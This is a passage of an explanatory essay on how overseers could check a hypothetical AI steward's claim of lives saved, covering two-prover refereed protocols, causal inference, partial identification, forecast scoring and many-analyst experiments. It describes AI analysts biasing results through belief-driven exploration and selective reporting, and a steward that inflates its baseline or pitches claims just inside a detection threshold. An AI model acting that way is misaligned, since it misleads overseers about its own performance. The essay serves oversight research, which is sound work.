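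### Choosing the better of two models

So far the judge has been able to look inside the disputed reasoning, but a judge comparing two baseline models might only be able to give each one an input and see its output, because the code is secret or too complicated to follow. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman studied this case in *Refereed Learning* (2026). Two parties called provers advise the judge, and at least one is honest. The judge wants the model with the lower average error, but establishing the ground truth is expensive. In their example, the models predict how proteins interact, and testing a prediction takes laboratory work.

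Suppose the steward's model and the rival's each predict whether anyone died of infectious disease in each of 290,000 villages on each day of the ten years before the steward took office. That makes about 2³⁰ cases, or a billion, and checking one means sending someone to search a village's records. The models disagree in 100,000 cases. Only those cases can show which model is better, and a judge who checked cases at random would find one only about once in 10,000 checks. The judge needs a random sample of the disagreements but cannot find them alone, and cannot trust either party to choose the sample.

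The judge first establishes how many disagreements there are, using what Canetti and colleagues call a certifiable sum. The steward says there are 100,000, with 60,000 in the first half of the list and 40,000 in the second. If the total is false, at least one of the half-totals must be false too, and an honest rival can say which. The steward then divides that half, and after 30 rounds only one case is left. The judge runs both models on that case. The parties then swap roles so the judge also tests the rival's total.

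Next, the judge draws a certifiable sample by picking a random number up to 100,000, say 37,000, and asking for the 37,000th disagreement on the list. When a party names a case, the judge confirms that the models disagree on it and uses another certifiable sum to confirm that exactly 36,999 disagreements come before it. Neither party can influence which case comes up. The same method would help against a steward that holds a million records and shows the judge only the fifty best, if the rival can see the whole list.

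The judge still has to learn what happened in the sampled cases. If both parties can consult the village records, the judge asks both about each case. The first time their reports differ, the judge sends someone to check, and from then on believes only the party that was right. One check is therefore enough, however large the sample. If the parties cannot consult the records, the judge must check every sampled case.

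For yes-or-no predictions like these, the model the judge chooses will almost certainly have an error rate at most (1 + ε) times that of the better model. The judge can make ε arbitrarily small, but a smaller ε requires more sampled cases. By the formula in the proof, a 95% chance of success requires about 430 sampled cases for ε = 1, which allows up to twice the better model's error rate, and about 21,000 for ε = 0.1. With only one prover, the judge would have to check the ground truth in almost every case to do as well.

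Baselines are numbers of deaths, so errors in them vary in size, and this weakens the guarantee to a factor of (3 + ε). One very large error can outweigh thousands of small ones, so the judge samples cases in proportion to the gap between the two models' predictions and works out each model's share of their combined error in each case. Let *a* be the better model's average error and *b* the worse model's. Their predictions must differ by at least *b* − *a* on average, so the better model's share in this sample averages at most *a*/(*b* − *a*). If *b* is more than three times *a*, this is less than half, and the judge can tell from a large enough sample which model is better. Otherwise, the judge may choose the worse one.

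If the better model is off by 10% on average, the judge could therefore end up with one that is off by slightly more than 30%. That limit would still rule out a model that is typically 47% too high, as the steward's 5.0 million is if the truth is 3.4 million. If the better model is off by 20%, the limit is slightly more than 60%, and the judge could end up with such a model. The guarantee only limits the chosen model's error relative to the better model's, so when both models are bad, the judge gets a bad baseline. The cases also can't include the disputed decade without the steward, because nobody observed it.

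The parties do most of the computation. In general they have to find every case where the models disagree, and the number of possible cases doubles with each yes-or-no detail needed to describe one, so 100 details give about 10³⁰ cases. Canetti and colleagues proved that no general method with a purely relative guarantee can avoid this exponential growth in computation, because the models may disagree in just one case, which the parties would have to search for. Seeing the models' code does not help in general, unless certain logic problems that computer scientists believe to be extremely hard turn out to be easier.

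The search is manageable if each model depends on only a few known details. If each depends on ten, the parties need to try about a million combinations, however many other details there are. The judge can also accept a small absolute error in addition to the relative one. If differences of less than one case in a thousand don't matter, the parties can find enough disagreements by ordinary random sampling. A judge deciding whether the steward saved 0.4 million or 2.0 million lives can probably accept that error, so the exponential growth of the search may not be a serious obstacle here.

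### Honest opposition, a precise question and a checkable fact

Every two-party protocol needs at least one party that is honest, or opposed enough to the other to behave as if it were. Canetti and colleagues expect their methods to work with two self-interested parties if exposing an error earns a large reward and being exposed brings a harsh penalty. They report that competing parties already use one refereed delegation protocol commercially. But if the steward and the rival both benefit from a high baseline, neither will point to the false half. An honest rival must also be able to find the error, and some arguments may contain a flaw that neither side can locate.

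Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that a judge can realistically expect to have two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful, and ask when one system would be enough. One answer is that it can be enough when the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same even if a small fraction of the facts behind it are wrong. The judge can then check facts at random. If a conclusion would survive errors in 1% of death records, a steward has to falsify more than 1% to change it, and 300 random checks would find at least one false record at least 95% of the time. Random checks are little use when a conclusion depends on one particular fact, such as whether a virus was already spreading between people before the steward contained it, so in those cases the judge needs a rival that can identify which fact to check.

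The parties must also agree on exactly what they are computing, and a fixed estimand does not settle that. The steward and the rival could combine their models into one program with a setting for each assumption. The program might give 5.0 million with the steward's settings and 3.4 million with the rival's, even if neither side has made a calculation error. The judge could then switch the settings one at a time to see which account for the 1.6 million gap, although the answer may depend on the order of switching.

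The last step also has to be something the judge can check, like a sum, a line of code or a village's death records. If most of the gap comes from the rate at which new pathogens would have emerged without the steward, the judge knows which number is in dispute but has no record to check it against.

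## What can be checked when the counterfactual was never observed

The missing record is an instance of what the statistician Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the fundamental problem of causal inference.

### One outcome is always missing

In Holland's model, a unit *u* is whatever receives a treatment, such as a patient or a country. Y(u, t) is the outcome if the unit receives treatment t, and Y(u, c) is the outcome if it receives the alternative, c. The effect of t relative to c is the difference between them:

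effect = Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

A unit receives either t or c, so nobody can observe both outcomes. In the disease example, the unit is the whole world in the steward's tenth year, Y(u, t) is the observed 3.0 million deaths, and Y(u, c) is the disputed baseline.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that the unit would have stayed the same without the intervention. Someone who flicks a switch and sees a light come on assumes that it would otherwise have stayed off, which is reasonable unless the light has been flickering by itself. A before-and-after comparison makes the same assumption about the whole world. The other way is to estimate an average effect by giving some units the treatment t and others the control c. That takes many units, so the judge would have to look at regions or individual policies. Both methods rest on assumptions that nobody can test directly,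 so once a dispute has been narrowed, the remaining disagreement may be about an assumption and not a fact.

### Four kinds of dispute

A rival's chance of winning depends on what it is disputing:

| Kind of dispute | Example | Can the rival win outright? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The steward's model counts one pathogen twice | Yes |
| Data | The model uses a transmission rate that laboratory records contradict | Yes, if the judge can trust the records |
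| Predictive fit | The model badly overpredicts deaths in past years | It can discredit the model, but not prove its own |
| Identifying assumption | Five new pathogens would have spread without the steward | Only if known facts contradict the assumption |

The critics of the Millennium Villages paper won on arithmetic and data, but left the identifying assumption about the national trend open.

Rival estimates built on different assumptions are common in public policy. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) calls them "dueling certitudes". In 2010 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of US legislation, predicted that a health care reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, predicted that the reform would raise them by $562 billion. He objected to the office's assumptions,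 not its calculations.

In another of Manski's cases, a panel judged two rival estimates. In the 1990s the research institute RAND estimated that cutting US cocaine consumption by 1% would cost $783 million by controlling supply in the countries that produce the drug, or $34 million by treating users. The Institute for Defense Analyses replied that action against supply in those countries would cost only a few tens of millions a year. A National Research Council committee chaired by Manski examined both studies and found neither estimate usable. The rival study did not give the government a number it could rely on, but the committee could explain why.

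Manski and Daniel Nagin used Utah records to ask whether confining young offenders makes them more likely to reoffend than treating them outside an institution. They found that changing one assumption, about how judges choose sentences, could reverse the conclusion. If judges already choose whichever sentence minimises reoffending, the records imply that confining everyone would increase it. If judges confine only the offenders they consider high-risk, the records suggest that confining everyone would reduce it.

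### Testing an assumption indirectly

Data that cannot confirm an assumption may still contradict something that follows from it or from the model that uses it. The simplest check is to withhold the data from some past years and have the model predict them. About 5.1 million people a year were dying of infectious disease ten years before the steward took office, and 4.2 million when it did. The steward's baseline implies that deaths would have risen by 19% over the next ten years. If its model predicts a similar rise from the earlier starting point, it will predict 6.1 million deaths for a year that actually had 4.2 million.

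The steward would then have to explain why the danger grew just when it took charge. It may have a good explanation, such as cheaper equipment for making viruses. The rival's 2% decline would fit the earlier decade exactly, but that shows only that the old trend was steady. AI forecasters are also hard to test on past events, because a system trained on later records has already been given the outcomes it is supposed to predict.

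*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) explains placebo tests, in which the analyst estimates an effect on something the treatment could not have changed, so the right answer is zero. Suppose the steward took over some regions before others and compares the two groups to estimate how many lives it saved. The rival can apply the same method to deaths in the year before the first takeover. If the result is 300,000 lives saved, the groups already differed, and that difference probably distorts the later estimates too. A result of zero is reassuring, but the groups could still have diverged later for reasons other than the takeover.

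Comparison regions can also supply a baseline. Suppose annual deaths fall from 60 to 40 per 100,000 people in regions the steward runs, and from 50 to 42 in regions it does not. The method called difference-in-differences subtracts the second decline, 8, from the first, 20, and attributes the remaining 12 to the steward. It assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the steward. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, calls this assumption questionable, and adds that even when it holds, the result applies only to the places where policy changed. The method also underestimates the steward's effect if the steward stops an outbreak before it spreads to a comparison region, because that region benefits too.

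Randomisation removes the need to assume that the groups were alike. The steward could draw lots among 200 regions, start a vaccination programme in 100 of them immediately and start it in the rest two years later. Until then, the later regions show roughly what would have happened in the earlier ones without the programme. Staggering the start without drawing lots gives weaker evidence, because the steward might start where deaths are about to fall anyway. Even a perfect experiment measures only two years of one programme, and a small trial may not predict what happens when everyone takes part.

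### When the steward acts everywhere

Most of these comparisons need places that the steward left alone. Imbens and Xu state this requirement, called overlap, as Pr(W = 1 | X) < 1, where W is 1 for a unit that receives the treatment and X is the unit's observed characteristics. For every kind of region the steward governs, there must be some chance of finding a similar region it doesn't govern. If the steward takes over every region at once, the probability is 1 everywhere. The judge can still test models on the years before the takeover, but has no ungoverned regions to compare with in the years after it.

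Overseers could prevent this by leaving some variation in place. Manski gives a reason to do so even if nobody wants to measure credit. He considers a planner who does not know which of two policies is better and wants to limit the greatest possible shortfall from the best choice. Such a planner divides similar people between the two policies.

Suppose an established policy saves 100 lives a year in each region and a new one might save anywhere from 60 to 180. Using the established policy everywhere could forgo up to 80 lives per region each year, and using the new one everywhere could forgo up to 40. If the planner gives the new policy to a random two-thirds of regions, it forgoes at most about 27 lives per region on average, whichever policy turns out better. The random assignment also gives the planner a comparison group.

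Overseers might apply the same idea to the steward and leave a random tenth of regions to their old health ministries. That would help measure how well the steward handles malaria or tuberculosis. It would be much less useful for new pathogens, because a steward that contains them in nine-tenths of the world also protects the remaining tenth. The assumption that accounts for most of the 1.6 million gap is therefore among the hardest to test by experiment.

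### How well people estimate a missing baseline

In a few cases, researchers can compare an estimated baseline with one from an experiment. Robert LaLonde made the best-known comparison in 1986, using a US programme that gave up to a year of job training to people with very poor prospects. The programme had chosen participants at random, so its control group provided a trustworthy baseline. According to Imbens and Xu, the training raised later annual earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men.

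LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from national surveys, as an analyst without an experiment would have to do. The new estimates varied widely with the method and the comparison group, and many implied that training had greatly reduced earnings. Tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to identify which estimates matched the experiment. The comparison groups were very different from the trainees. Men in the two main surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000 on average in 1975, compared with $3,000 for men in the experiment.

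Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with modern methods, using a subset of the men for whom more earnings data exist. They also tried discarding people who had no close counterpart in the other group, which changed the experimental estimate as well:

| Survey supplying the baseline | Experimental estimate | Estimates from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | $1,794 | All positive, several close to $1,794 |
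| CPS, close counterparts only | $1,911 | Centred around $1,911 |
| Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) | $1,794 | $4 to $2,420 |
| PSID, close counterparts only | $306 | All negative |

The last row matters most for a judge who hopes that agreement between rivals will reveal the truth. Once the groups were comparable, the different methods gave similar answers, but with the wrong sign. The sample was small enough that chance could explain the gap between these answers and the experimental result. Still, a judge without the experiment would have seen several methods estimate that training reduced earnings.

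The CPS results look much better, but they may have been partly luck. Imbens and Xu ran a placebo test on earnings in 1975, before the training began, and every method gave a large negative effect with both surveys. The test correctly indicated that the groups differed in ways the data did not capture, but it would also have led a cautious judge to reject the CPS estimates that happened to be right. Imbens and Xu conclude that modern methods can be highly credible when such tests support them, as in a study of lottery winners that used six years of their earlier earnings.

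LaLonde's problem was easier than the steward's in most respects. He was estimating the effect of a short programme and could compare its participants with thousands of people outside it. Errors in a ten-year baseline for the whole world could well be larger.

### Reporting a range

Even when the evidence doesn't determine a single value, it may rule out many. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes a method called partial identification. An analyst starts with assumptions that nearly everyone accepts and reports every value consistent with both those assumptions and the data. Stronger assumptions narrow the range, but fewer people will believe them.

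More data of the same kind will not necessarily narrow the range. Suppose the steward runs 60% of regions, and deaths fell in 70% of the others. If we assume nothing about the steward's regions, the share of all regions where deaths would have fallen without the steward is between 28% (0.4 × 0.7) and 88% (28% + 60%). Counting deaths in a thousand more regions, 60% of them also run by the steward, would leave the range just as wide. If the steward runs every region, the range is 0% to 100%.

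Ranges calculated without assumptions are often too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that these ranges often include zero for an average effect, so they do not show whether a treatment helped or harmed. They become informative once people can agree on a few further facts.

In the disease dispute, suppose both sides accept that the diseases already known when the steward took office would have killed 3.2 million people in year ten. Suppose they also accept, from laboratory work on the pathogens the steward contained, that new diseases would have killed between zero and 2.0 million more. The baseline is then between 3.2 and 5.2 million deaths, and the steward saved between 0.2 and 2.2 million lives a year. This range excludes a baseline of 2.5 million, so it also rules out the charge that the steward did net harm. The steward's claim of 2.0 million lives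 saved and the rival's figure of 0.4 million both remain possible.

If the steward had published a baseline of 4.8 to 5.2 million, it would be very useful for a rival to show that the agreed facts are consistent with a baseline as low as 3.2 million, even if the rival defended no baseline of its own. But overseers should not reward the rival just for widening the range, or it will invent absurd scenarios. They could require it to state the assumption behind each extension of the range and show that no agreed fact contradicts that assumption.

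Whether such a wide range is useful depends on the decision. It settles whether to keep the steward if people require it to save at least 100,000 lives a year, but not if they require a million. Decision makers may also dislike ranges. In a story that Manski thinks may be apocryphal, President Lyndon Johnson told an economist, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." But institutions can work with ranges. The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as a spread of probabilities since 1996.

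### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can verify

A judge who needs a best estimate within the range could ask several forecasters for one. Normally, the judge would make them careful by paying them according to how close they come to the truth. A counterfactual outcome is never observed, so the judge needs something else to compare their answers with.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring forecasts against other forecasters' answers when the outcome can't be observed. The organiser divides forecasters with good track records into separate teams and pays each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict their answers is to try to find the right answer.

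Karger and colleagues first tested this on ten questions whose answers would soon be known, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases. They offered one group of online participants prizes for forecasts close to the outcome, and another group prizes for forecasts close to those of an expert panel. A third group had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. On a second measure, which used the participants' full range of forecasts, the first group did better than the second, with −0.61 against −0.51.

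They then asked two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters how many US deaths from Covid-19 each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would prevent. The teams worked separately, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.83. The forecasts of deaths under existing policies are the easiest to check, and they were far too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and about 379,000 occurred. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September.

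Reciprocal scoring can also reward forecasters for discounting what they know. Suppose a forecaster has private evidence for a disease baseline of 3.8 million but expects the others to say 5.0 million. If matching the others matters nine times as much as being right, the forecaster's best report is 0.1 × 3.8 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 4.88 million. Large teams that share information make it less likely that only one team has the evidence. But forecasters might also all settle for the same quick guess, or collude across teams. In a survey after the Covid-19 exercise, 7 of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

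Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, which rewards a report for how well it predicts another forecaster's report. Suppose two forecasters study separate samples and each judges the pathogen threat to be high or low. When one finds it high, the other also finds it high 80% of the time; when one finds it low, the other finds it high 30% of the time. The judge converts the first forecaster's report into a prediction of 80% or 30% and scores that prediction against the second's report. If the second is honest, the first does best by being honest too. But both could say "high" without examining their samples, and they would then score better than two honest forecasters.

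Other methods ask people to give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. Karger and colleagues cite evidence that one of these, Bayesian truth serum, made online survey responses more honest. These methods depend on assumptions about what respondents expect of one another, and an honest answer can still be wrong.

A judge who has yet to choose a policy can also collect a forecast for each option and later check the forecast for the one chosen. But paying only for that forecast creates a new reason to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager choosing between two developers. Current forecasts give A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. An expert believes A's chance is 70% and agrees with the forecast for B. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because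 the expert has not improved B's forecast. If the expert pretends that B is incompetent, the manager hires A and the expert is paid for correcting A's forecast.

Chen and colleagues proved that a payment scheme can make honesty the only best policy for each forecast only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The judge can choose at random and divide the payment for forecasts about the chosen option by that option's probability. If the judge has a 99% chance of keeping the steward and a 1% chance of restoring the old ministries, payments for forecasts about the ministries are multiplied by 100 when the ministries are chosen. On average, a forecaster then gains nothing by influencing the choice.

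If the steward really saves 2.0 million lives a year, a 1% chance of removing it for a year would lead to 20,000 additional deaths on average. Reducing the chance to 0.01% lowers that to 200, but the payments for the unlikely option must then be ten thousand times their normal size, and the judge's greatest possible loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Lotteries over single policies in single regions would risk far fewer lives. The method works only for forecasts made before the choice, because a lottery held now can't show what would have happened over the past ten years.

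*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that a judge can avoid randomising by asking a single expert only which option to choose. If the expert's payment depends on the result in the right way, the expert will recommend the option that the judge would prefer. But a recommendation to keep the steward doesn't include an estimate of how many people would have died without it, so it can't be used to decide how much credit the steward should get. The theory also assumes that experts have no stake in the choice beyond their pay. The steward or a competitor would have a stake in governing, so the payment would have to outweigh the value of governing.

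## Why competent rivals reach different baselines from the same data

Even an analyst with no stake in the result has to make many choices to get from the data to an estimate. For the disease baseline, the analyst must decide which countries' death records to trust, how to fill the gaps in them, how many past years to use, how to treat an unusual pandemic year and what kind of model to fit. Seven choices with three defensible options each allow 3⁷, or 2,187, different analyses of the same data. Because of this flexibility, which researchers call analytic flexibility, the steward and its rival can reach very different baselines without either making a mistake.

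### Analysts with nothing to defend

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams of researchers analyzed the same records of soccer players and referees to test whether players with dark skin were more likely to get red cards than players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. The estimates ranged from 11% lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to almost three times the odds. The teams' expertise, their prior beliefs and the ratings they gave one another's work explained little of the spread. A judge who trusted only highly rated analyses would therefore probably still have faced much of the disagreement.

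Results also varied widely when 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for government social programmes. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, report effects ranging from large negative to large positive, and the teams' choices of statistical test explained very little of the variation. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams were testing several hypotheses, since the data offered more than one measure of immigration and covered six areas of policy, from jobs to housing. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had meant to imitate the common situation in social science where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that look suitable for testing it. A fixed estimand would address much of Engzell's objection but would not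 remove all the disagreement, because teams still split on the much narrower red-card question.

AI analysts' results vary too, even when nobody assigns them a side. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models make 480 attempts at analysing reappointments to public posts in a Canadian province. Runs with the same model, prompt and settings could give different results, and the estimated slopes varied in sign as well as size. Most of the differences came from data preparation choices about sorting, missing values and which records to include. In most runs, though, the relationship was not statistically significant, so the practical conclusion was often the same.

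A single choice can account for nearly all of the disagreement. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 AI agents study ten years of trading in a stock-market fund. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it shrank by 4.6% a year. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation between agents on this question.

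Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers comment on each report. Many agents revised their methods, but the spread of estimates barely changed. The spread narrowed sharply within some groups only after the agents read the five top-rated reports, and much of that narrowing came from imitation. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the steward and its rival come to agree after reading each other's work, the judge can't assume that the evidence persuaded them.

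### Analysts with a side

The steward and its rival do have something to defend. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested how much an AI analyst's instructions affect its conclusion in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. They used the red-card data, METR's early-2025 trial of AI coding tools, and US election surveys with questions about television news. For each dataset, they fixed the hypothesis and the estimand, then ran four models with five personas, or instructions describing the analyst's attitude. The personas ranged from a sceptic who expected the hypothesis to be false to an analyst told to maximise the evidence for it.

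An AI auditor read the full record of each of 4,946 runs and passed 3,303. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was higher with the persona most determined to confirm it than with the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the coding trial. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most aggressive instructions and just over 20% of those with neutral, sceptical or optimistic ones. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Simply telling the analyst that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

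In another experiment, a stated belief was enough to change agents' results. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenage mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. They ran 20 agents for each belief on each question, for a total of 160 analyses. They described the belief to each agent in a short paragraph and told it to analyse the data rigorously, without ever asking for a particular result.

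On the immigration question, the AI agents can be compared with 42 of the human teams, which George Borjas and Nate Breznau had sorted by their views on immigration. For each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population, the two camps' estimates of the change in support for welfare differed by 2.8 percentage points on average. The AI agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship. The two groups of agents still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.8 points.

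Those gaps come only from analyses that passed review. An AI reviewer from a different company passed 137 of the 160 analyses, or 86%, and the pass rates for opposing beliefs did not differ significantly. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields then judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and 31 passed by majority vote. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, and the AI reviewer matched their majority verdict on only 28 of the 40. The reviews are therefore weak evidence that any particular analysis was sound, but they show that a judge relying on such reviews would accept respectable-looking work from both sides.

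Like readers of a published paper, reviewers in this experiment saw a summary of the final analysis but not the other models the agent had tried. Bertran and colleagues' auditor saw the whole record, which is probably why it caught so many of the most aggressive runs.

### How the gap opens

Miao and colleagues' agents each worked through ten rounds, fitting ten models per round and using the results to decide what to try next. After the last round, each agent chose one of its 100 models to report. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap between them then grew for two reasons. They gradually moved towards different kinds of model (exploration), and they reported models that suited their beliefs better than the average model they had tried (selection). Both contributed substantially on all four questions.

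This may explain why belief alone had so little effect on Bertran and colleagues' analysts. They were not told to work through 100 models, and a belief has more effect when an analyst has more results to react to and choose from.

Suppose the steward and its rival go through the same process with the disease data:

| Stage | Steward's baseline | Rival's baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in round 1 | 4.0 million | 4.0 million | None |
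| Average in round 10 | 4.4 million | 3.7 million | 0.7 million |
| Reported | 5.0 million | 3.4 million | 1.6 million |

Exploration accounts for 0.7 million of the gap and selection for the other 0.9 million.

Biased exploration can be hard to recognise because each step has a reason. In the immigration experiment, two agents with opposing beliefs found almost the same negative relationship in a simple regression. The agent opposed to immigration took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The agent in favour suspected that differences between countries explained it, and adjusted for them. Either response is reasonable, but an analyst who looks for faults only in unwelcome results will drift towards welcome ones. Likewise, a steward whose first model gives 3.9 million might suspect that the model underestimates new pathogens, while a rival with the same result sees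 no reason to look further.

The agents also favoured measures that tended to support their views. Models using the number of immigrants already living in a country usually gave negative results, while models using recent migration more often gave positive ones. The odds of using recent migration were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration ones. Both measures are defensible, so a reviewer who saw only one analysis would have no reason to object to its choice of measure.

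### What a respectable lower baseline proves

If a rival can nearly always find a respectable baseline below the steward's, finding one is only weak evidence that the steward is wrong. Suppose the rival has a 98% chance of finding a defensible baseline under 3.5 million if the steward's 5.0 million is too high, and a 95% chance if the steward's figure is correct. A judge who initially gave a 50% probability that the steward's figure was too high should then raise it to about 51%. Showing that the steward counted a pathogen twice would be much stronger evidence, because the rival could not show that if it weren't true.

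This makes it cheap to create doubt. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. A rival could run a thousand searches for $1,680 and publish the ten lowest baselines as if they were independent studies. All ten could be free of errors, so a fine for objections the judge rejects might never apply. The steward could defend an inflated baseline in the same way.

Overseers could log every model each party fits, but the log would not include a search that a party ran privately beforehand. The judge therefore also needs some idea of what other analysts would have found.

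This tactic does not work on every question. Gao and Xiao reanalysed a published study of a policy change in 216 ways and found a positive effect every time, although it was typically about half the published estimate once they dropped some questionable control variables. A critic could reasonably dispute the size of the effect but would struggle to find a defensible analysis that reversed it. Whether a rival's lower baseline means anything depends on how widely defensible baselines vary.

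### Locating a claim among defensible analyses

Reporting a range of analyses is an old idea. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* traces it through several fields, including climatology, where researchers compare the results of many models. But listing the alternatives by hand is slow, and the list depends on what one analyst thinks of. Miao and colleagues propose using AI agents to generate the alternatives and measuring how unusual a reported result is among them.

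Their measure is the m-value, short for multiverse value. The more familiar p-value keeps the analysis fixed and describes how often different data would give a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. The m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. If t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the defensible ones, then

m = 2 × the smaller of Pr(T ≤ t₀) and Pr(T ≥ t₀)

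The factor of two allows for results that are unusually high or low. A result with an m-value of 0.05 is among the most extreme 5% of results from defensible analyses.

Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value with a method they call Agentic Bootstrap. A language model writes a neutral persona and others with opposing beliefs. Several agents then analyse the data under each persona and log every model they fit, including those they would never have reported. Reviewers discard analyses with serious errors, and the rest form the distribution. For the immigration question, 4,392 of about 6,000 analyses remained, and the process cost roughly $100. The central 95% of their estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. Uncertainty about how to analyse the data was therefore much greater than the uncertainty reported in any one analysis.

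Suppose overseers do the same for the disease baseline and 4,000 analyses pass review. As in the earlier example, their results are normally distributed around 4.0 million with a standard deviation of 0.4 million:

| Claimed baseline | Analyses at least as far out on that side | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 million (the steward) | About 25 | 0.012 |
| 3.4 million (the rival) | About 267 | 0.13 |
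| 2.5 million (a charge of net harm) | Probably none | Below 0.001 |

The steward now has a hard time presenting its figure as the natural reading of the data, and the judge can ask which choices put it so far from most of the others. The rival's figure is low but not exceptional. A rival that claimed net harm would be even further from most of the estimates than the steward is. In more than 99% of the analyses, the baseline is above the 3.0 million deaths that occurred, so nearly all of them imply that the steward saved lives.

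A baseline with a low m-value can still be correct. The steward might, for example, have laboratory evidence about new pathogens that the other analysts lacked. Being in the middle also doesn't make 4.0 million the most probable baseline. If most of the 4,000 analyses extend the old trend, they share an identifying assumption that their agreement doesn't confirm.

Parties could also learn to stay just inside the limit. If the judge questions only claims with m-values below 0.05, the steward can report 4.78 million and the rival 3.22 million without having to justify their figures. They would still be about 1.6 million apart. The m-value can expose extreme claims, but a judge who wants to know how much credit is in doubt should look at the whole distribution.

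Miao and colleagues applied the method to 897 analyses by the human immigration teams and found m-values below 0.05 in 13.5% of them. Random choice among the AI agents' analyses would give 5%. The share was 40% among statistically significant human results and 16.7% among the agents' significant results. They consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. Another possible explanation is that people use methods the agents didn't try, since about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that none of the agents used.

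### Which analyses to compare with

An m-value depends on the set of analyses used to calculate it. Suppose the overseers replace half of the 4,000 disease analyses with ones that assume new pathogens would have kept emerging, and the new estimates centre on 4.6 million with the same spread as before. The steward's m-value rises from 0.012 to 0.16, and the rival's falls from 0.13 to 0.07. The rival now has the more unusual figure, although nobody has learned anything new about disease. Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value has meaning only relative to a declared set of analyses. When they rebuilt their set with another company's model, the human results kept almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.93. This suggests that the choice of model made little difference, but both sets could have left out the same options.

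Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary seven kinds of choice. Such lists appear to leave out a lot. Bertran and colleagues sorted their AI analysts' decisions into fixed categories, but *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that 33% of the 1,120 decisions in one set of red-card analyses fitted none of them. Balaji and colleagues instead built a list from the code of 204 AI analyses and 19 by human teams, and found 317 points where analysts had made different choices. Of the most heavily used decision points, 60% had no counterpart in the earlier list. About 7% to 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report, so a judge who reads only the reports will miss some choices.

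Building the list from code doesn't give the same result every time. Repeating the last stage on identical input gave between 281 and 317 decision points, because rarely used ones were hard to classify consistently. The common ones were much more stable, and all 40 that more than ten analyses had reached in one version appeared again in a second. The evidence comes from a single dataset, but it suggests that overseers can find the main choices this way, even if they never get a complete list.

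Leaving options that produce high baselines off the list makes the steward look more extreme than it should, and leaving off those that produce low baselines does the same to the rival. Each party therefore has a reason to point out omissions that hurt it, and asking a rival to do this may be more useful than asking it for another low estimate. Each party also has a reason to propose poor options that help it, so someone else has to decide which options are defensible.

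In Gao and Xiao's system, AI agents judge which analysis choices are valid before any results exist. One agent lists the possible choices in a published study, and another rates each as valid, questionable or invalid and specifies the appropriate significance test. A third agent then runs the analyses, and a fourth checks the code. The system produced 1,755 estimates from ten published papers, at $28 to $96 per paper. Because the options are screened in advance, nobody can reject one because they dislike its result.

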